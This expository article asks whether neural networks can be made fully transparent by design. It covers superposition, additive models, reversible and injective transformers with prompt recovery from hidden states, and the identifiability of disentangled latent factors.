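# Limits of Intrinsic Interpretability: Can a Neural Network Be Made Fully Transparent by Design?

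## What a transparent neural network would have to show

Intrinsic interpretability means building a neural network so that people can read its computation directly. In the more common approach, post-hoc explanation, engineers train a network for accuracy alone, and researchers then use separate tools to work out what it does. Whether the intrinsic approach can produce a network with no unread parts depends on what "reading" a network would involve.

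### From an input to an output

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. The input first becomes a vector, or list of numbers. For an image, these numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each one. Each layer then multiplies its incoming vector by a table of weights, which are numbers set by training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

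If the incoming vector is (2, 1), a neuron with weights (3, −4) computes 3×2 − 4×1 = 2 and outputs 2. A neuron with weights (−1, 1) computes −1×2 + 1×1 = −1 and outputs 0. Without this nonlinear step of replacing negative results with 0, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication. The vector at each layer is the network's hidden state. After the last layer, the program produces a score for each possible label or, in a language model, each possible next token.

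Anyone who has the weights can print all of these numbers, but a large network is still opaque because nobody knows what most of them stand for. For example, knowing that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 output exactly −1.3 is useless until someone finds out what the neuron does.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention moves information between tokens: for each position it works out how much weight to give the others, and adds in a weighted mixture of what they hold. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and is the multiply-then-ReLU kind of block described above (newer models use variants). A language model's "neurons" are the units inside its MLPs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write each layer's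 update, leaving aside a rescaling step, as a sum:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

A token's final vector is its starting vector plus everything the components add to it. To explain one behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that is enough to produce it.

### Features and superposition

Researchers usually interpret the numbers inside a network as representing features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here". A feature often corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and the further the hidden state vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept it represents and influence the network's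 behaviour.

In the simplest case, each neuron would represent one feature. In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this happens because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

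The smallest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" trains a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five are usually present, the network represents the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

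Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at −0.81 on the other two features. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours appear together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two that are present read only 0.19 each. The scheme works only because such coincidences are rare. There is much more room in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

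How much real language models rely on superposition is disputed. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis for large models, and point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known evidence, because the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron had architectural faults that muddled its later layers. With newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data, Cammarata found at least 99 percent of the neurons in the classifier's last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

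Part of the disagreement is about where to look. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position in between, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference.

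Even if every neuron were clean and well labeled, nobody could read the labels of all the neurons a large model needs on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

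### Explaining a network afterwards, or building it to be read

Post-hoc tools analyze a trained network without changing it. Some vary the input and measure how the output changes. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the hidden state, or train a second network to rewrite the hidden state as a sum of a few candidate features. Each of these methods produces a separate approximation of the model.

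Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using a separate explanation to make a black box model understandable. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Matching outputs is also weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model works. Race correlates with age and criminal history in American arrest data, so an explanation that uses race can imitate a model that does not take race as an input.

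Tools that switch off components inside the network avoid some of these problems, since they test the model itself. Their findings tend to be local and fine-grained, and are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of designs for language models, defines intrinsic methods by causal necessity. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. This test is useful, but every neuron in an ordinary opaque network also lies on that path. Being on the path therefore doesn't show that a component is interpretable, and the test depends mostly on what "interpretable" means.

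### A model whose parts add up

The clearest case of a readable model is much older than deep learning. A generalized additive model gives each input feature its own function and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

An invented risk score for pneumonia patients uses three features, and the example patient is 70 years old with low blood pressure and asthma. The last column adds one interaction, an extra 5 points for patients who are over 65 and have asthma.

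| Term | Additive model | With one interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 |
| Age 70 | +6 | +6 |
| Low blood pressure | +4 | +4 |
| Asthma | −3 | −3 |
| Over 65 and asthma | no such term | +5 |
| Score | 17 | 22 |

In the additive model, the explanation is exact and complete. Asthma lowers every patient's score by 3, so this patient would score 20 without it.

The −3 makes asthma look protective. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a real case in which a model trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma, because the hospital had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the model for triage would have steered them towards less care. A doctor who can see the −3 might catch the mistake.

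With the interaction, no single number, including the −3, gives asthma's contribution for every patient. Removing asthma from the 70-year-old lowers the score from 22 to 20, so asthma was adding 2 points, but for a 40-year-old it still subtracts 3. Fitting a purely additive model to these scores would not solve the problem. If half the patients are over 65 and asthma is equally common in both age groups, the best additive fit gives asthma a contribution of −0.5, which is wrong for both groups.

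A modeller can add a function for each pair of features and still plot every function, with curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. But three features make three pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and language involves interactions among more than two features. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, but it is less readable than that suggests, because each layer computes its term from everything that earlier layers have added. The terms add up exactly once the network has run, but deleting one changes the later ones, so the sum does not predict the effect of an intervention.

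### What counts as transparent

Lipton distinguishes three meanings of a transparent model. The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and step have an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, which might, for instance, be proven to converge on a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three senses, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

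None of the three comes free with a type of model. A linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to simulate than a small neural network. Its weights may have clear names and still be fragile: as Lipton notes, the link between vaccination and flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. For a network with billions of weights simulation is out of the question, and training comes with few guarantees. Decomposability is the sense that most intrinsic designs are after, and it is a vague one. Four narrower questions make it easier to check:

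1. Does the hidden state preserve the information in the input?
2. Do the parts mean what their names say?
3. Does the explanation correctly predict what happens when someone changes the parts it names?
4. How much of the computation does the explanation cover?

A design can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A layer that shuffles the pixels of an image in a fixed order preserves all the information but makes it no easier to read. A layer that reduces its input to a few named concepts is designed to discard information. The additive risk score fully meets the criteria for prediction and coverage, but its names are less reliable, since the term labelled "asthma" mostly reflects the effect of the treatment.

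Coverage is the easiest requirement to overlook. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a researcher identifies an MLP as retrieving facts about Paris. The finding can be correct and hold up under every intervention, even though the researcher has missed other components that also retrieve those facts. A complete explanation, however, may be too long for anyone to use.

### The case for readable models, and where it applies

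Besides criticizing post-hoc explanation, Rudin also argues that high-stakes decisions often don't require an opaque model. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of the forms will contain an error. An algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules produced a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and it predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and fixing them.

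This is a strong case, but the evidence comes mostly from tables, where each column (age, prior arrests) already means something, and Rudin makes the claim for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that neural networks generally have no advantage over simple models on tabular data, but do have one on raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use by itself. They maintain that image networks can also be interpretable without losing accuracy, but grant that the definition of interpretability changes. A person can check the entire calculation of a short rule list, while an interpretable image network offers a visual account of some intermediate steps. The success of three rules against COMPAS is therefore a good reason to try a simple model first on a table of court records,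 but very little reason to expect a language model that a person can check in full.

Designers of language models have to find readable parts elsewhere, and Gao and colleagues sort the attempts into five families. Functional transparency gives the computation an explicit mathematical form, as in additive models. Concept alignment ties internal variables to concepts that people can name. Representational decomposability puts separate factors in separate regions of the hidden state. Explicit modularization splits the network into modules and uses a router to pick which modules handle each input. Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise standard network to use few connections or few active units, as in weight-sparse transformers. Most of these designs have run only at small or moderate scale, and researchers have no agreed way to score them. They often report sparsity or modularity instead,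 but a sparse network can still have parts with no stable meaning.

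## Recovering the input from a reversible network

One test of a transparent network is whether its hidden state preserves the information in its input. Engineers can guarantee this by building the network from reversible layers, so a simple calculation turns any hidden state back into the input. Ordinary language models have no such layers, but mathematicians have proved a weaker version of the property for them.

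### Layers that run backwards

A standard residual layer adds something to its input: y = x + F(x). To undo it, one would have to subtract F(x), but computing F(x) requires x, which is the missing quantity. Additive coupling avoids the problem by splitting the vector into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and changing only one of them:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ + F(x₁)

The first half passes through untouched, so it is still there afterwards. Anyone who has the output can compute F(y₁), which equals F(x₁), and subtract it:

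x₁ = y₁

x₂ = y₂ − F(y₁)

If x₁ is 3, x₂ is 5 and F squares its input, the layer outputs 3 and 5 + 9 = 14. To invert the layer, we compute F(3) = 9 again and subtract it from 14 to get 5. This layer leaves the first half unchanged, so the next layer keeps the second half and adds a function G of it to the first. If G subtracts 10 and then applies ReLU, G(14) is 4 and the output is (7, 14). We recover the input by undoing the second layer (7 − G(14) = 3) and then the first (14 − F(3) = 5).

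Neither F nor G has an inverse, since F sends both 3 and −3 to 9, and G sends everything below 10 to 0. The layer can still be inverted because the backward calculation only runs F and G forwards. F can therefore be any function that always gives the same output for the same input, even a neural network with a billion weights that nobody understands. Someone inverting the layer needs a copy of F but doesn't need to know how F works.

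The main restriction is that the output must contain as many numbers as the input, so a reversible network can't shrink its hidden state from one layer to the next.

### Reversible image and language models

Researchers first widely used coupling layers in normalizing flows, a type of generative model. They train a reversible network to turn images into noise with a simple, known distribution, then run it backwards on new noise to produce new images. Reversibility also lets them calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any image, by correcting for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around that image. Additive coupling needs no correction, because shifting x₂ by an amount that depends only on x₁ leaves volumes unchanged.

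RevNet (2017) brought the same idea to image classifiers, though a few of its layers still discarded information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon removed those layers in i-RevNet (2018). Image classifiers usually lower the resolution as they go, for instance by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values. i-RevNet moves the four values into separate channels at a single location, which lowers the resolution without losing information. Only the last step, which turns the final hidden state into class scores, is irreversible. On ImageNet, the standard test with a thousand categories of photograph, i-RevNet was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. This result showed that a classifier can work well without throwing away irrelevant detail, contrary to what many researchers had believed.

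The more recent reason to build reversible networks is memory. Training works backwards from the output to adjust the weights, and at each layer it needs that layer's hidden state. Standard training stores all of these states, so memory use grows with depth, while a reversible network can recompute them. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, describe three reversible transformers. One is a pair of coupling layers with attention and the MLP in the roles of F and G:

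new q = q + attention(p)

new p = p + MLP(new q)

The other two, midpoint and leapfrog, compute each state from the two before it. In the simplest midpoint version, the next state is the previous state plus a multiple of f(current state), so subtracting that multiple from the next state recovers the previous state.

Gal and colleagues trained standard, midpoint and leapfrog versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. At the small size, the standard model had a slightly lower loss on held-out text (2.90, against 2.91 for midpoint and 2.94 for leapfrog). At the large size, the reversible models had lower losses (2.62 for midpoint and 2.61 for leapfrog, against 2.70). Recomputing the states typically takes 30 to 50 percent more computation, but it lets the same GPU hold batches almost ten times as large. Gal and colleagues also made an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, SmolLM2, reversible,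 and its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 50.4 to 49.0 percent.

Researchers have since applied reversible training to much larger models. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, reports training a model with about 120 billion parameters on a single machine with eight GPUs. There is no matched comparison with an ordinary model, because one would not have fit on the machine. *RevFFN* (2025) applies reversible blocks to fine-tuning, again to save memory. *R³Mem* (2025) adds reversible modules to Llama 3.1-8B, so that running the model in one direction compresses a text and running it in the other restores it. This work is about efficiency and storage. It shows that reversibility reduces accuracy only slightly, at least at the sizes where anyone has made the comparison, but it doesn't make attention or the MLP easier to interpret.

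### Why an ordinary transformer keeps the prompt

Several parts of a standard transformer can map different vectors to the same output. Layer normalization, the rescaling step before each block, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread, so it gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13). One might therefore expect some different prompts to produce the same hidden state.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last token. The model uses this state to predict the next token. With probability one over the random starting weights, the map from prompts to these states is injective, meaning that every two different prompts produce different states. This remains true after any finite number of training steps.

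The theorem is compatible with layer normalization because a language model receives token sequences rather than arbitrary vectors, and a finite vocabulary and maximum length allow only finitely many sequences. A model can therefore map infinitely many vectors to the same output and still map every prompt to a different one.

The first step of the proof is to fix a pair of prompts and find which weights would give them the same final state. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states, as a function of all the weights θ. A transformer's operations (multiplication, exponentials, division by positive numbers, smooth activation functions) are all analytic, which means that a power series describes them exactly near any point. Combining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so h is analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure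 zero, meaning a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

A made-up model with a single weight θ illustrates this. It accepts two prompts, s = 1 and s = 2, and its final state is θ²s − θs². The first prompt gives θ² − θ and the second gives 2θ² − 4θ. These are equal only if θ is 0 or 3, and a weight drawn at random from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 3. The assumption that the network is analytic matters because functions such as ReLU, which is not analytic, can cause collisions much more often. If the final state were ReLU(θs), every negative weight would send both prompts to 0, so half of all possible weights would cause a collision.

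To show that h is not zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, we can switch off all the layers, so that the final state is the starting vector for the last token and its position, and choose different starting vectors. If they differ only earlier on, we can set one attention head to put almost all its attention on the first mismatch and copy information about that token to the last position. The collision set for this pair therefore has no volume, and because there are finitely many pairs, neither does the union of their collision sets.

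Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot move a whole region of weights onto values that cause collisions. In the toy model, no training step could move every θ between 1 and 2 to exactly 3, where a collision occurs. Each step is an analytic function of the weights, and outside a set of measure zero it only stretches and bends the space around each point. It therefore can't flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none, whatever the training data.

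The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer (the usual type, in which no position uses information from later ones) with analytic activation functions, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. The activation assumption is realistic, since all 18 models the researchers surveyed satisfy it. Exceptions to the theorem have to be constructed, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

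The assumptions about training are further from practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the hidden states of every layer and to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. But the extended proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision arithmetic, which are both common in training. The theorem is a good reason to expect no collisions in the models people use, but direct evidence has to come from searching those models for collisions.

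Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in two ways. They first ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code through six models and compared the final states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. One of the closest pairs they inspected was two copies of the same code, one with extra blank lines at the end.

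They then took the ten prompts whose final states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared every pair of results for each prompt. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. That count fits Gemma 3-1B, whose vocabulary gives over 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2, the other model tested, has only about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 13 billion pairs in total. Both tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the second concentrates on the ones most likely to collide.

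### From hidden states back to text

An injective map has an inverse in principle, but the theorem does not provide a way to compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT can try each token in the vocabulary as the next one, run the model, and check which produces the observed state.

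Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with values 1, 2 and 4. Its state at each position is the token's value plus 0.3 times the previous state. Someone enters a three-token prompt, and an observer who has the model sees only the states 2, 1.6 and 4.48.

| Position | Tokens known so far | Observed state | State if a | State if b | State if c | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
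| 1 | none | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | b |
| 2 | b | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | a |
| 3 | b, a | 4.48 | 1.48 | 2.48 | 4.48 | c |

The prompt was "b a c". The search takes at most nine trials, three for each position, although there are 27 possible three-token prompts. For a 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary, it takes at most about a million trials, while there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. If the observed states contain some error, the right token is still the nearest match as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

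A million trials is still slow, so SIPIT tries the most promising tokens first. It puts an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the model's state closer to the observed one. It then tries tokens in order of how close their starting vectors are to the adjusted vector.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten were random sequences. SIPIT took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one GPU, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying tokens in random order. HardPrompts, an older gradient method for finding approximate prompts, took even longer and recovered none. SIPIT also worked on larger models with weights rounded to four bits. Recovering ten tokens took an average of 112 seconds in Mistral-7B and 549 seconds in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large. In both models,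 SIPIT tried only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested SIPIT's released code on GPT-2 with 100 ten-token prompts from the web. SIPIT again recovered every prompt, at 0.65 seconds per token. The paper's own method, which chooses a token only after the gradient search has finished, took 18 to 31 seconds per token and made some errors, mostly on common short words. These errors are detectable because a wrong token leaves a much larger mismatch with the observed state.

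However, SIPIT needs the states at every position, while the theorem concerns only the last state. An algorithm given only the last state cannot check its guess for the first token before guessing the second, so each candidate is a whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for this case to future work.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer that had learned to predict the next token, then trained a second network to reconstruct inputs of up to 512 tokens from the transformer's last state. The second network got about 5 percent of the tokens right, barely more than the 4.7 percent it got with an untrained transformer. It got 33.5 percent right when the first transformer had instead learned to reproduce its input.

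Badger concludes that the hidden states of language models contain little information about their input. This seems to contradict the theorem, but the two results are compatible if "contain" means that a decoder can extract the information with a reasonable amount of computing. Badger defines practical invertibility this way, with a limit of about 24 hours on a modern GPU. Two prompts can have different final states even if the difference is too small or too complex for a trained decoder to use.

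### Exact inverses and rounded numbers

A coupling network is invertible because every possible output vector comes from exactly one input vector. A researcher can therefore make any edit to its hidden state and calculate the input that would produce the edited state, though that input may not look like a real image. A transformer is injective only on its finite set of prompts. Almost every vector in its state space does not correspond to any prompt, so an edited state usually has no matching input.

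Both guarantees also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and a coupling layer adds F(x₁) = 45.6 to x₂ = 0.123. The sum is 45.723, which the machine stores as 45.7. Subtracting 45.6 gives 0.1, so the last two digits of x₂ are lost. Real hardware keeps more digits, but small errors can grow over many layers. If a layer shrinks the difference between two vectors, undoing the layer magnifies that difference and any rounding errors. Gal and colleagues find that a reversible network is stable in both directions only if its layers neither amplify nor damp what passes through them.

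For transformers, the danger is that rounding moves two nearby states to the same point. Von Strauss shows that rounding each coordinate to a grid cannot merge states if the grid spacing is less than m/√d, where m is the distance between the closest two states and d is the number of coordinates. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where m = 0.620 and d = 4,096, the limit is about 0.01. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models, no sampled prompts collided at eight bits per number, but a few did at four bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

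Counting alone shows that some collisions exist in practice. If Llama-3.1-8B stores each of its 4,096 coordinates in 16 bits, a final state has 65,536 bits. Picking one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible final states, and some of these prompts must share a state. The model accepts prompts over thirty times that long. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, which is about real numbers with unlimited digits, and nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. But on a real computer, the last state cannot be a perfect record of every long prompt. SIPIT uses the states at every position, which together can be a perfect record because their number grows with the length of the text.

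### What the recovered input explains

Being able to recover the input matters mostly for privacy, because a company that sends hidden states to someone else's server instead of the text has in effect sent the text. Interpretability researchers can also use the theorem as a baseline. When a probe fails to find some fact about the prompt in a hidden state, it is not because the model has erased that fact.

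Neither coupling layers nor the theorem explains what the network did with its input. The proof begins with random weights, and an untrained transformer that outputs nonsense is injective with the same probability as a trained one. Injectivity therefore can't be evidence of a readable computation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. If the extension holds, the list of next-token probabilities also preserves the input, but that list doesn't fully explain the model.

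One experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that a model's state can preserve information that makes no difference to its answer. They took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", yet in the last layer of Mistral-7B all the final states were at least 3.49 apart, so they still distinguished between the passages. Someone who recovered the full prompt from one of these states would not learn which part of it had led to "dog".

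The same problem arises in a network that is reversible by design. Imagine two loan models, each a single coupling layer. The first half of the input is the applicant's record, and the second half is a 0, to which F adds 1 if the model approves the loan. F depends only on income in one model and only on postcode in the other. When both models approve an applicant, they output the same record and a 1, and inverting either model recovers the original input exactly. The recovered record includes both income and postcode, so it doesn't show which one the model used. To find out, someone has to read F, or change the postcode and rerun the model.

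In this example, income and postcode stay in separate parts of the hidden state. Further coupling layers could spread both across every coordinate, and inverting the network would still recover both exactly.

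## When hidden factors can be separated

In a disentangled representation, each coordinate (or block of coordinates) tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as income or postcode. For pictures of simple shapes, the factors might be size, position and brightness. Designers rarely have labels for these factors. They can train a network without labels to make its coordinates statistically independent, but those coordinates often don't match the factors, because the same data can have many different sets of independent coordinates.

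### Two independent variables, rotated

Suppose the size z₁ and brightness z₂ of a shape are independent standard normal variables, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

A shape with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 3 has u ≈ 2.83 and v ≈ −1.41. Across all shapes, u and v have mean 0 and variance 1, as z₁ and z₂ do. The joint probability density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which always equals u² + v² (both are 10 for this shape). So u and v are also independent standard normals.

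Nobody can tell from the pictures, however many they collect, whether z₁ and z₂ or u and v are the real factors. One program could pick z₁ and z₂ at random and draw the shape. Another could pick u and v at random, rotate them back, and run the same drawing code. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but in the second, changing u changes size and brightness together.

Hidden factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard, under which each learned coordinate must be an invertible function of exactly one true factor. A network may list brightness first and measure it on an unusual scale, but it may not mix brightness with size. A weaker standard groups the factors into blocks and allows mixing within a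 block but not between blocks.

The rotation trick relies on the factors following a bell curve. If two fair coins are each scored +1 or −1 and their sum is 2, their difference must be 0, so the sum and difference are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to unmix signals. As *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, a sum of independent variables is generally closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so an algorithm can find the original variables by looking for the combinations least like a bell curve. If the mixing is linear and at most one factor follows a bell curve, ICA identifies the factors up to order and scale.

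### Nonlinear mixing

Neural networks compute nonlinear functions, and for nonlinear functions, assuming that the hidden factors are independent is not enough to separate them, whatever their distributions. Darmois gave the basic construction that shows this in 1952. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can keep height as the first coordinate and replace weight with each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two coordinates together still determine the weight. The same method works if we start with weight or body mass index instead of height, and in general almost any quantity computed from the data can serve as an "independent component".

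Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the mixing functions. They published a fuller version in 1999. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version that directly concerns disentanglement. Let z have d > 1 coordinates and a density that factorizes, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f from the possible values of z onto themselves such that:

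- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for almost every u and for all i and j
- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u

The first condition means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so f entangles the factors completely. The second means that z and f(z) have the same distribution.

The proof reduces every case to the rotation of normal variables. It converts each coordinate to its percentile and then to the matching point on a bell curve, rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and undoes the two conversions. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.50, 0.84) becomes (0, 1) on the bell-curve scale. The 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, −0.71), which converts back to (0.76, 0.24). Lowering only the second factor, from 0.84 to 0.50, changes both output coordinates to 0.50.

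If a learning method finds the true factors z, another model with factors f(z) produces exactly the same data, and the method's answer is completely entangled with respect to f(z). The data therefore give no basis for choosing between the two models. Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable network can exploit, but any success depends on assumptions about both the model and the data.

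### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time had useful assumptions built in. The six methods they tested were all variants of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder turns an image into a few numbers (ten in this study), and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. A penalty pushes the distribution of these numbers towards independent standard normals, and each method strengthens or modifies this penalty.

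The researchers trained every method at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images, such as rendered cars and coloured shapes, with 50 random seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. They used the known factors of each image to score the models on six measures of disentanglement. One measure, for example, is high when a single coordinate carries much more information about a factor than the next best coordinate.

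The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a bad penalty strength often beat a run with a good one because it had a better seed.

Some runs scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels, because reconstruction error and similar label-free scores did not consistently predict disentanglement. They also used labels to choose a method and penalty strength on one data set, then tested those settings with a new random seed. On the same data set and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model 80.7 percent of the time. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent, only slightly better than chance, when the measure also changed.

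### Extra information that rules out the rotation

Extra information about how the data were generated can rule out the false solutions. Suppose each picture carries a label, A or B. In group A both factors have variance 1, but in group B size has variance 4. The covariance of the rotated pair, u and v, is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in group A and 1.5 in group B. This rules out u and v because they are dependent in group B, while the true factors are independent in both groups.

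In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) allow the label to be the time of a recording or the recording's own history, so it doesn't have to name a factor. They train a classifier to distinguish real data-label pairs from pairs with randomized labels.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general theorem of this kind. The data are x = f(z) + noise, with n hidden factors. Given the label, the factors are independent, and each has a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal. The label sets k parameters for each factor. The theorem assumes that:

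1. f never sends two different sets of factors to the same output.
2. The noise blurs the data without destroying information (its Fourier transform is zero only on a set with no volume).
3. The k statistics that describe each factor's distribution, such as z and z² for a normal, are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent.
4. There are nk + 1 label values whose parameters vary in enough different ways. If we subtract the parameters for one label value from those for each of the others, the differences form an invertible nk × nk matrix.

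Any model of this form that fits the data distribution perfectly then recovers the factors' statistics up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, each learned factor depends on only one true factor. Two normally distributed factors whose means and variances both change need 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 label values.

The factors can't be separated if only their means differ between groups. If group B had a higher average size but the same variance, u and v would also have higher averages, and they would still be independent within each group. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case always leaves a rotation undetermined.

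In their simulations with five factors and 40 labelled segments, the learned factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three VAEs that did not use labels failed to recover the factors. The simulations were built to meet the theorem's assumptions. With real data, nobody can directly check that the hidden factors are independent given the label. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete data, but the researchers later found an error in that proof and withdrew the extension.

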